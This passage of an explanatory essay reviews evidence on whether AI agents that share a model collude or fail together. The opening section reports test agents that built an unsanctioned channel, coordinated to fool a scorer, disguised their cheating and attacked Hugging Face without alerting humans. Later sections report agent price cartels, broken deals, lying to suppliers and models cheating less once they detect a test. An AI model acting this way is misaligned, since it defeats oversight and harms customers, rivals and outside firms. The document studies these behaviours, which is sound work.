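In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had tried to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to post messages to each other and used it to coordinate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of examining the records at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models,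 and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The first agent on the main message board could not complete its task by the permitted method and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. Over five days, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks and wanted a general way to make the test's automatic scorer mark their tasks as passed.

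About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over. The newcomer divided the work into projects and assigned parts of them to hundreds of other agents, which often delegated in turn. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When one agent stopped responding, a teammate announced that it would take over the job and waited for objections before doing so. The rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky step, and some agents overwrote each other's work or posted under the wrong name.

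The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could assign several motives to each agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group.

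Some agents nevertheless volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might produce useful information for the group. Many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or believed they had already ruined their chances. One still had a large budget but gave up its attempt after others pressed it to, reasoning that its own chance of success was already close to zero.

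The agents also shared a mistaken assumption. After reading a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they put enormous effort into disguising their cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check this. Hundreds of agents reviewed each other's work for days without correcting the assumption.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused entirely, and they found none that tried to alert a human. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

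The incident casts doubt on some of Drexler's conditions. OpenAI meant to restrict communication between the agents, but they created a channel anyway. The large number of agents did not prevent cooperation either, partly because the attack didn't need all of them. An agent could not have stopped the attack just by refusing to join, though it might have by alerting a human.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about what they did. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records, and they did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail. They note that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their willingness to help.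 The investigators had no comparison group of unrelated models, so they could not tell how much of the cooperation came from sharing a model.

The agents' interests also differed from those of competing firms. Each had an agent-relative goal, passing its own task, but one agent's success did not lower another's score, and a method that fooled the scorer for one would help hundreds. They had the same developer, similar tasks and much the same instructions. None could gain a customer by exposing the others, as a rival firm usually can. The incident therefore shows how quickly copies can organize when their interests coincide, but not whether they would do so when one firm's gain is another's loss.

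## What happens when AI agents run competing businesses

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to work against each other, but rival shops usually have reason to. Pricing experiments include that conflict. A seller can win customers by undercutting the others, but all the sellers earn more if nobody undercuts. Competitors collude when they act together to keep prices high, and they collude tacitly if they never communicate. If sharing a model makes competitors collude, sellers that all run on one model should charge more than sellers that run on different models.

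Most early experiments could not test whether sharing a model affects prices, because every seller used the same software. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that copies of a simple learning algorithm can settle on high prices without communicating. Fish and colleagues later got the same result from pairs of GPT-4 agents given a short instruction to maximize long-run profit. Measuring the effect of sharing required running the same market with different models and comparing the prices.

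### Four sellers, four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) did this with four sellers and four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its developer's cheapest model and ran at the lowest reasoning level available. A firm that let AI make most of its decisions would probably choose a stronger model, so the figures for each model are weak evidence of how the developers' best models would behave.

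Lee tested 11 kinds of market. In four of them, all the sellers ran on the same model. In six, two sellers ran on one model and two on another. In the last, each seller had a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 periods. Lee instructed the agents to maximize their firm's long-run profit, without mentioning undercutting or coordination, and they could not communicate. In each period, an agent saw everyone's prices for the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and a short note it had written to itself. It then set a new price.

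Each unit cost a seller 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, the level at which no seller could gain by changing its price alone. Four sellers acting as a single monopolist would have charged 2.05. A seller's profit per period was about 0.08 at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. Lee's main measure, the collusion index, places the sellers' actual average profit π on the scale between the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

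Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N).

An index of 0 means the sellers earned only the competitive profit, and 1 means they captured the whole monopoly gain. An average profit of 0.17, for example, gives an index of about 0.74. The index can be negative if prices were very low, or so high that most customers stopped buying, so it has to be read together with the price. The figures below are averages over the last 50 periods of each run.

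| Sellers' models | Collusion index | Average index of the same models' uniform markets | Average price | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
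| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Results in the uniform markets varied widely by model. Claude and Gemini sellers captured 79% and 72% of the monopoly gain, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, so sharing a model is not enough to produce collusion. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices instead drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, which is more than a monopolist would have charged, and the sellers still earned little.

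Mixing the models did not consistently reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with the corresponding uniform markets, the six two-model markets ranged from 0.36 lower to 0.25 higher, and averaged about 0.04 lower. The most collusive market overall paired Gemini with Claude.

Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the uniform average. Half of its runs ended near the competitive price, and its customers did almost as well as they would have under full competition. This is the experiment's best evidence that diversity protects customers, but on Lee's main statistical test the effect is no longer significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures, although it is on a second test. The experiment also used only four models and so included only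 one four-model market, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of having many models from the effect of this particular combination. A repeat with four other models would help settle the question.

### Why some mixtures raised prices

Lee traces much of the pattern to the first 30 periods. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. The sellers then cut their prices, quickly at first. After about 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing them, so the market stayed near whatever price it had reached. Because Gemini sellers started and stopped at the highest prices, a market with two of them tended to settle at a higher price than it would have without them.

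A model's behaviour can depend heavily on its competitors. When DeepSeek sellers competed only with each other, they often undercut one another by a cent at a time until little profit remained, but alongside Gemini sellers they earned 87% of the monopoly gain. Claude sellers started with lower prices than Gemini sellers, and in markets with DeepSeek, the early price cuts led them to lower their prices further before they stopped adjusting.

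The identical opening prices are a clear case of copies of a model reacting alike without considering each other. Lee did not make the models deterministic, and the agents had no history to copy from, yet hundreds of them chose the same price to the cent. The opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek sellers, however, varied widely. Opening at the same price also did not always benefit the sellers. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had an incentive to leave. These sellers all made the same mistake, and there was no seller with different habits to reveal it by cutting its price.

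One model could also keep prices from settling across a whole market. In most runs, GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly toward their rivals' prices, and their rivals responded to these changes. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. A single unusual model may therefore disrupt a stable arrangement among its competitors, but prices can become erratic instead of competitive.

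The sellers that raised prices earned less than the sellers that followed them. In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the monopoly gain from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller in every period. When a rival newly undercut them after prices had settled, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, in which followers charge slightly less than the leader and take more of the sales. A regulator that looked for the most profitable firm would find a follower, which might never have raised its price.

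### Patience, information and other algorithms

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about diversity. They mostly used agents based on one open model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied the agents' goals and information. When two patient agents competed, prices rose 22% above the competitive level. The rise was 10% when one agent was patient and the other prioritized immediate profit, and 7% when both were patient but one had less access to its competitor's past prices.

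Their explanation uses the same kind of repeated game as the earlier calculations about reputation, but here the rivals' punishment protects the cartel. Suppose that a seller earns π_C per period while everyone keeps prices high. If it undercuts, it earns π_U for one period, after which its rivals respond by charging the competitive price forever and it earns π_N. With a discount factor D, it does better to keep its price high when

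π_C/(1 − D) ≥ π_U + Dπ_N/(1 − D),

which means when

D ≥ (π_U − π_C)/(π_U − π_N).

In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34. With a competitive profit of 0.08, the threshold is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A seller that values next period's income at more than 54% of this period's should therefore resist that particular cut, provided it expects the punishment. Every seller has to be patient enough, so one impatient seller can end a cartel that the others would have maintained.

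The seller also has to expect its rivals to notice a price cut. If they cannot see its prices, undercutting is safer and the cartel is weaker, which fits the lower prices in the experiment with unequal data. This is a problem for the argument from rivalry, because the close monitoring that helps firms catch a competitor cheating its customers also helps them catch one undercutting the others.

Firms that use the same base model can still differ in both ways, because a firm can give its agent a shorter time horizon or withhold data from it without changing the model. Keppo and colleagues varied the instructions and the situation, while Lee kept those the same and varied the model. The two results are compatible, since copies of a model may compete because their owners want different things, and different models may collude because their owners gave them the same task and information.

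The number of sellers complicates the comparison. Keppo and colleagues found that prices rose 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and only 3% with five. In Lee's four-seller markets, prices were about 13% above the competitive level with DeepSeek, close to Keppo's 11%, but about 43% above it with Claude. The two experiments used different versions of DeepSeek's models and different rules for demand, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, adding a fourth seller may lower prices much less with some models than with others.

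Model size made little difference to prices. When a 32-billion-parameter agent competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for two agents of equal size, although they took much longer to get there. The larger agent led and the smaller one followed, much as DeepSeek followed Gemini in Lee's experiment. Prices were much lower when a language model competed with a Q-learning agent, which learns from its own profits by trial and error. They were 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% when it continued to learn, and the two agents never sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Two language models from different developers are far more alike than a language model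 and a Q-learning agent, since both were trained on a lot of text about how companies set prices.

A simple bandit algorithm tries different prices, records how much each one earns and increasingly chooses the ones that earn the most. Hansen and colleagues showed in 2021 that sellers using such algorithms can end up charging more than the competitive price. In other work on bandits, this happened only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms.

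The prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier help to explain why being identical could matter so much here. Staying silent corresponds to charging a high price, and reporting corresponds to undercutting. If two identical algorithms start in the same state and involve no randomness, they will always make the same choice. Each therefore receives only 3 when both charge a high price or 1 when both charge a low price, and never the 5 for undercutting a rival that keeps its price high. Both learn that a high price pays better, without any information that the other exists. If one seller switches to a different algorithm, the two will sometimes choose differently, and whichever charges less will receive the 5.

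Sharing an algorithm therefore causes the high prices in this case. But the mechanism requires copies to make the same choices at the same time, and language models mostly do not. Their choices are partly random, and they can work out that undercutting would be profitable without having tried it. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did start with matching prices, but their prices stayed high even when the two models competed with each other.

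In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues studied language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid meets a seller's offer. Like Lee, they found that how readily sellers colluded varied from model to model. They also found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues came closest to Lee's question in 2026, using markets where two firms chose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much in these markets as pairs of identical models.

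The best evidence from real markets concerns German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. However, the study compared stations with and without software, so it cannot show whether both stations needed the same software. Lee's results suggest that two different programs could be enough.

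Together, the pricing studies provide little evidence that language models collude because they are copies, and better evidence that some models are much more inclined than others to keep prices high. The second finding may be more important for a market in which every firm uses the same model, because how the market behaves then depends heavily on which model it is.

### Rival vending machines

Unlike Lee's agents, those in simulations by Andon Labs, the startup behind Andon Market, can make explicit agreements. In the startup's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that it will be judged only on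 its final bank balance.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately. Like real competitors, each agent therefore pursues its own success and has reason to cooperate only when doing so benefits its own business.

Successive versions of Claude have behaved very differently in the Arena. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported in February 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model still fixed prices, but less often than its recent predecessors. Claude Fable 5 reversed that decline. In five Arena runs in June, it was the only model that started a price-fixing scheme. Opus 4.8 accepted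 invitations to fix prices, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

In other business simulations reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to form cartels, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

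Opus 5, tested in July, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its competitors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from two other developers. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents began coordinating prices after they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street. The agents emailed under pseudonyms, so their messages did not reveal which model a competitor ran on. These cartels show that agents can fix prices without sharing a base model or even a developer.

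The agents also cheated each other. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also tried to become its competitors' wholesaler and used discounts to put pressure on them. One might expect this from agents with agent-relative goals, since each joined a cartel for its own benefit and left when something else was more profitable. The betrayals may have unintentionally helped customers, but an agent that breaks promises to competitors may also break promises to customers.

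Some agents tried to preserve their cartels. When a competitor undercut the agreed prices, Opus 4.8 asked it to restore them and warned that a price war would ruin that competitor first. According to the argument from rivalry, competitors will watch for breaches and punish whoever commits them. Opus 4.8 responded to a breach in this way, but the breach was a price below the one the cartel had agreed.

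### How an update changes a whole market

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported the sharpest reversal so far. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time. GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, its competitors in four Arena games, did not collude either.

Suppose every shop on a street ran on Opus 5 and Anthropic replaced it with Opus 5.5. If the models behaved as they did in the Arena, every shop would stop joining cartels and start refusing them, even though no owner had changed an instruction. An update could also make the shops start joining cartels, as happened when Fable 5 followed Opus 4.8. If the shops used models from several developers, an update would change the conduct of only some of them.

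The size of the effect is uncertain because Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 faced different competitors and the samples were small (six games and four games). Opus 5.5 might have received more tempting offers from Kimi K3 than from Grok 4.7. But it rejected collusion many times in its reasoning, so a lack of opportunity cannot fully explain the effect.

An update can also improve one kind of conduct without changing another. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, whereas the earlier GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests. Both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol would have passed a test that checked only for cartels.

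A model could refuse to collude and still do well. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average final balance of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 against $11,182), but refusing to join cartels cannot explain that difference, because a solo run has no competitors to collude with. An owner who looked only at profits might still prefer Opus 5.

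Whether a market is safer with one model or several depends partly on how many sellers a cartel needs. Suppose half of the available models join cartels and half refuse, and a cartel works only if all four sellers in the market take part. If the sellers all use one model chosen at random, they will form a cartel half the time. If each seller independently chooses a model at random, they will form one only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Sharing a model is safer in this example only if someone makes sure that the model refuses, which reduces the chance of a cartel to zero.

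Lee's experiment shows why this example may overstate the protection that one honest seller provides. DeepSeek sellers often competed hard among themselves but followed Gemini to high prices, with no agreement for them to refuse. Opus 5.5's record concerns collusion that it recognized as collusion. A model can decline every invitation to fix prices and still match a competitor's high price because matching is profitable, and such matching is usually legal for human firms. Lee's Claude sellers kept prices high this way, though they ran on a smaller and older model than Opus 5.5. Researchers could test whether Opus 5.5 does the same by putting four copies of it in Lee's market. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 played only in Arena games with mixed line-ups, so those games cannot show whether copies of either model would have colluded more with each other than with other models.

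### What the simulations leave out

Agents in a simulation may behave worse than they would in a real business because they believe nobody can get hurt. Fable 5 once described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 once concluded that the simulation's rules allowed competitors to coordinate prices by message, and then did so.

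Agents may also behave better because they expect to be tested. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often cited honesty and integrity. A model that holds back to avoid a penalty might collude when it expects no one to check. Consistent with this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that external enforcement reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the prompt did not.

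Newer models seem to respond more strongly to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line of the prompt, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Andon Labs does not appear to have published an Arena result for Fable 5.2. A clean record there would be harder to interpret than the one Opus 5.5 earned in September.

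An AI agent may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test, and this problem is worse when firms share a model. If a regulator tested five firms' agents and all five behaved well for this reason, the five results would be no more informative than one. If the firms used unrelated models, at least one agent might not detect the test, and the regulator would see how it behaves when it doesn't detect monitoring.

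The agents' instructions also affect how they behave. Lee's agents and Andon Labs' agents had instructions to maximize profit and no lawyer or compliance officer to consult. A real company would probably add rules about competition law, and its employees might read some of the agents' emails. Lee used only one prompt and one type of market, but cites work by Fish and colleagues that found small changes in wording could change how much agents colluded. Several firms that copied the same badly worded prompt from a vendor could therefore raise prices together even if they used different models.

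Andon Labs has begun a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and compete to make the largest profit. By early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and all had lost money. They sell very different things, from printed funeral programmes to messages about Santa, so they compete for few of the same customers and have little to gain from fixing prices.

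## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Even if a firm buys its base model from a different developer than an offender did, its AI may overlook the same breach. The earlier deterrence calculations were based on the assumption that rivals shared a blind spot covering 30% of breaches. Nobody has measured such a blind spot, but researchers have given many models the same exam questions and compared their mistakes.

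### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models give the same answer is a misleading way to measure whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 81% of the questions, nearly always because both are right. Two models that are right only 60% of the time, also with unrelated mistakes, will agree on about 41%. The accurate pair agrees about twice as often, although its mistakes are no more alike.

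A better measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. If a question has k options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match with probability 1/(k − 1). If both models miss the same 90 four-option questions, they would match on about 30 of them by chance, a rate of 33%. If they matched on 54, their rate would be 60%.

### Shared wrong answers on exams and résumés

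*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers mostly open-weight models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM includes models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its questions have four options.

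| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of a shared developer (percentage points) | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Effect of a shared base architecture (points) | +7.6 | no data |
| Effect when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average (points) | +5.0 | +13.6 |

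On HELM, high accuracy in both models raised the rate of matching errors about six times as much as a shared developer did. Competitors that each choose the best model available may therefore make similar errors even if they buy from different developers. Part of the reason may be that accurate models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

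Some pairs of models made suspiciously similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Neither company had announced any connection between the two models. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

The same researchers also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, then used the scores to simulate hiring. For each job, every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms' rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have been turned down by all 20 firms (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview anywhere. If every firm had used the same model, they would all have interviewed the same people and turned down the other 75%. Part of the agreement between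 models was justified, because some applicants did not suit the job.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often strongest for models from the grader's own developer. Similarly, if a firm used an AI to examine a competitor's accounts, the AI could approve an incorrect entry because it would have made the same error.

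### The dispute over the baseline

All of these comparisons assume that unrelated models would choose among the wrong answers at random, but exam writers try to make wrong answers tempting. Suppose that on every four-option question, three quarters of mistakes fall on one tempting option and the rest are split evenly between the other two. When two unrelated models were both wrong, they would then give the same answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), almost exactly the rate on HELM.

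Differences in difficulty have a similar effect on how often two models fail together. If two unrelated models each miss 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones, and the exam contains equal numbers of both, each misses 20% overall. Both will miss the same question 6.25% of the time, compared with the 4% found by multiplying their overall rates.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model j gets item i right is

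Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard one. They then subtracted the predicted probabilities from the models' actual results and checked whether the remainders were still correlated.

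On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, the correlation shrank but some remained, and the models formed two clusters that matched their developer and model family rather than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models have some excess similarity.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why the HELM result is hard to interpret. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, but the correlation between them reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models. This happens because the method infers how difficult the questions are only from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the blind spot from the results. Jo and colleagues also prove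 that a flexible enough model of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the HELM models are nearly independent or so alike that the test cannot detect the similarity.

For the argument from rivalry, whether the baseline should adjust for the difficulty of cases depends on the purpose of the estimate. A breach goes unpunished if every competitor misses it, whether because it is hard to see or because their models share a defect, so an estimate of that risk should not adjust for difficulty. An estimate of whether a firm would benefit from switching to another model must adjust for it, since a case that is hard for every model will be hard for the new one too. Human auditors would provide a useful outside standard. If auditors easily spot a fraud that every model misses, calling the case difficult does not explain the failure.

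*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) analysed answers from 395 models across 27,842 questions. The median agreement between two models was 0.498 after a correction for chance and −0.018 after an adjustment for difficulty. These figures come from different measures, so the gap between them is not the share of agreement that difficulty explains. They cover only the 3,253 of 77,815 possible pairs (4.18%) that had enough answers in common. The difficulty adjustment is based on the models' own answers, so it could hide a shared blind spot, as it could on HELM. Future Shock, a small website that tracks AI progress, published the analysis with only summary data, so outsiders cannot recalculate the main result. The analysis adds modest support to what Jo and colleagues found on HELM, but it is weak evidence on its own.

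Zinner's smaller follow-up is in some ways more informative, because ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions. A small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families after the adjustment. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures rose more than fourfold, so a hostile input may cause several models to fail together when they would otherwise fail separately.

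Another way to allow for tempting answers is to see which mistakes the rest of the models make. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten sets of questions, asking each question five times. For each pair, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often two mistaken models would coincide anyway. They then calculated the excess as

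κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected),

which is 0 when two models share no more mistakes than expected and 1 when they share every one. The average was about 0.14. Some of that may still reflect difficulty, because the expected rate uses each model's overall error rate and not its error rate on each question.

Multiple-choice tests can also produce similarities unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. Most of the pattern came from one small Llama model, and only a marginal excess remained after Ali corrected for it.

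### Questions that every model gets wrong

An AI that checks payments for fraud can miss a fraudulent payment only by approving it. When two such systems miss the same payment, they have necessarily made the same mistake, so the rate at which their wrong answers match when both fail is always 100%. The relevant measure for competing organizations is how often all their systems fail together.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly measured whether different models make the same mistakes, using 67 models from 21 providers, although not every model was run on every test.

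| Task | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, open answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

When the 79 science questions in the last row were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each of them correctly. Without the options, no model answered any of them correctly. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, because if ten models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. The open questions are the better comparison, since a competitor that suspects a breach has to work out what happened without a list of options. On those questions, even a large and varied group of models has some failures in common.

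The counts are small, and the 5.2% could plausibly be anything between 3.0% and 8.1%. A mistake in an answer key would also make every model look wrong. But the rate in mathematics was about two and a half times what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen attributes the gap to a common cause, which can't be detected from averages over pairs. A regulator that checked competitors' models two at a time would underestimate how often they all fail at once.

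Models can make correlated errors and still rarely all be wrong on the same question. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models had an average error correlation of 0.285, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent models by the formula for the effective number. Yet at least one of the seven was right on 99.8% of the questions. Their most common answer was right only 88.6% of the time, less often than the best single model (95.3%). As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a correct answer was nearly always available, but somebody would have had to know which one it was.

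Asking models how sure they are may not reveal the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered 46 science questions, and all four models tested got six of them wrong. The wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared had high measured confidence. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens, but a firm that sent a human only the cases its AI was unsure about would have missed these errors.

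### The same model, another model or another developer

A shared base model can still be harmful because it makes errors more correlated. When Chen asked one model the same questions repeatedly, the errors in its separate attempts had a correlation of 0.80. Between six different models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42. By the effective-number formula, five monitors that all use one model are equivalent to about 1.2 independent monitors, and five that use different models are equivalent to about 1.9. Competing firms would give their agents different instructions and records, which should lower the 0.80 correlation somewhat.

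Two models trained separately from the same base model tend to share more errors than two different models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies AI models as judges of other models' answers, included two judges trained from the same version of Qwen by the same procedure, but with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11. Two competitors that each fine-tuned the same base model on similar data might gain about as little independence by doing so.

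Choosing another developer's model, rather than another from the same developer, seems to make less difference. In Chen's tests on a mixture of subjects, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder exam, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model than those of a smaller Qwen. Using the Gemma model as the auditor did not reduce the number of shared errors. A competitor's choice of supplier is therefore weak evidence about whether it would catch a breach that the offender's AI overlooked.

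### Correlated forecasts

Firms also use AI to predict events, and a shared error could lead many of them into the same bad decision. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give the probability of "yes" for 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster.

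That figure exaggerates the similarity, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters choose numbers around 50% at random, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The correlation between their errors is then

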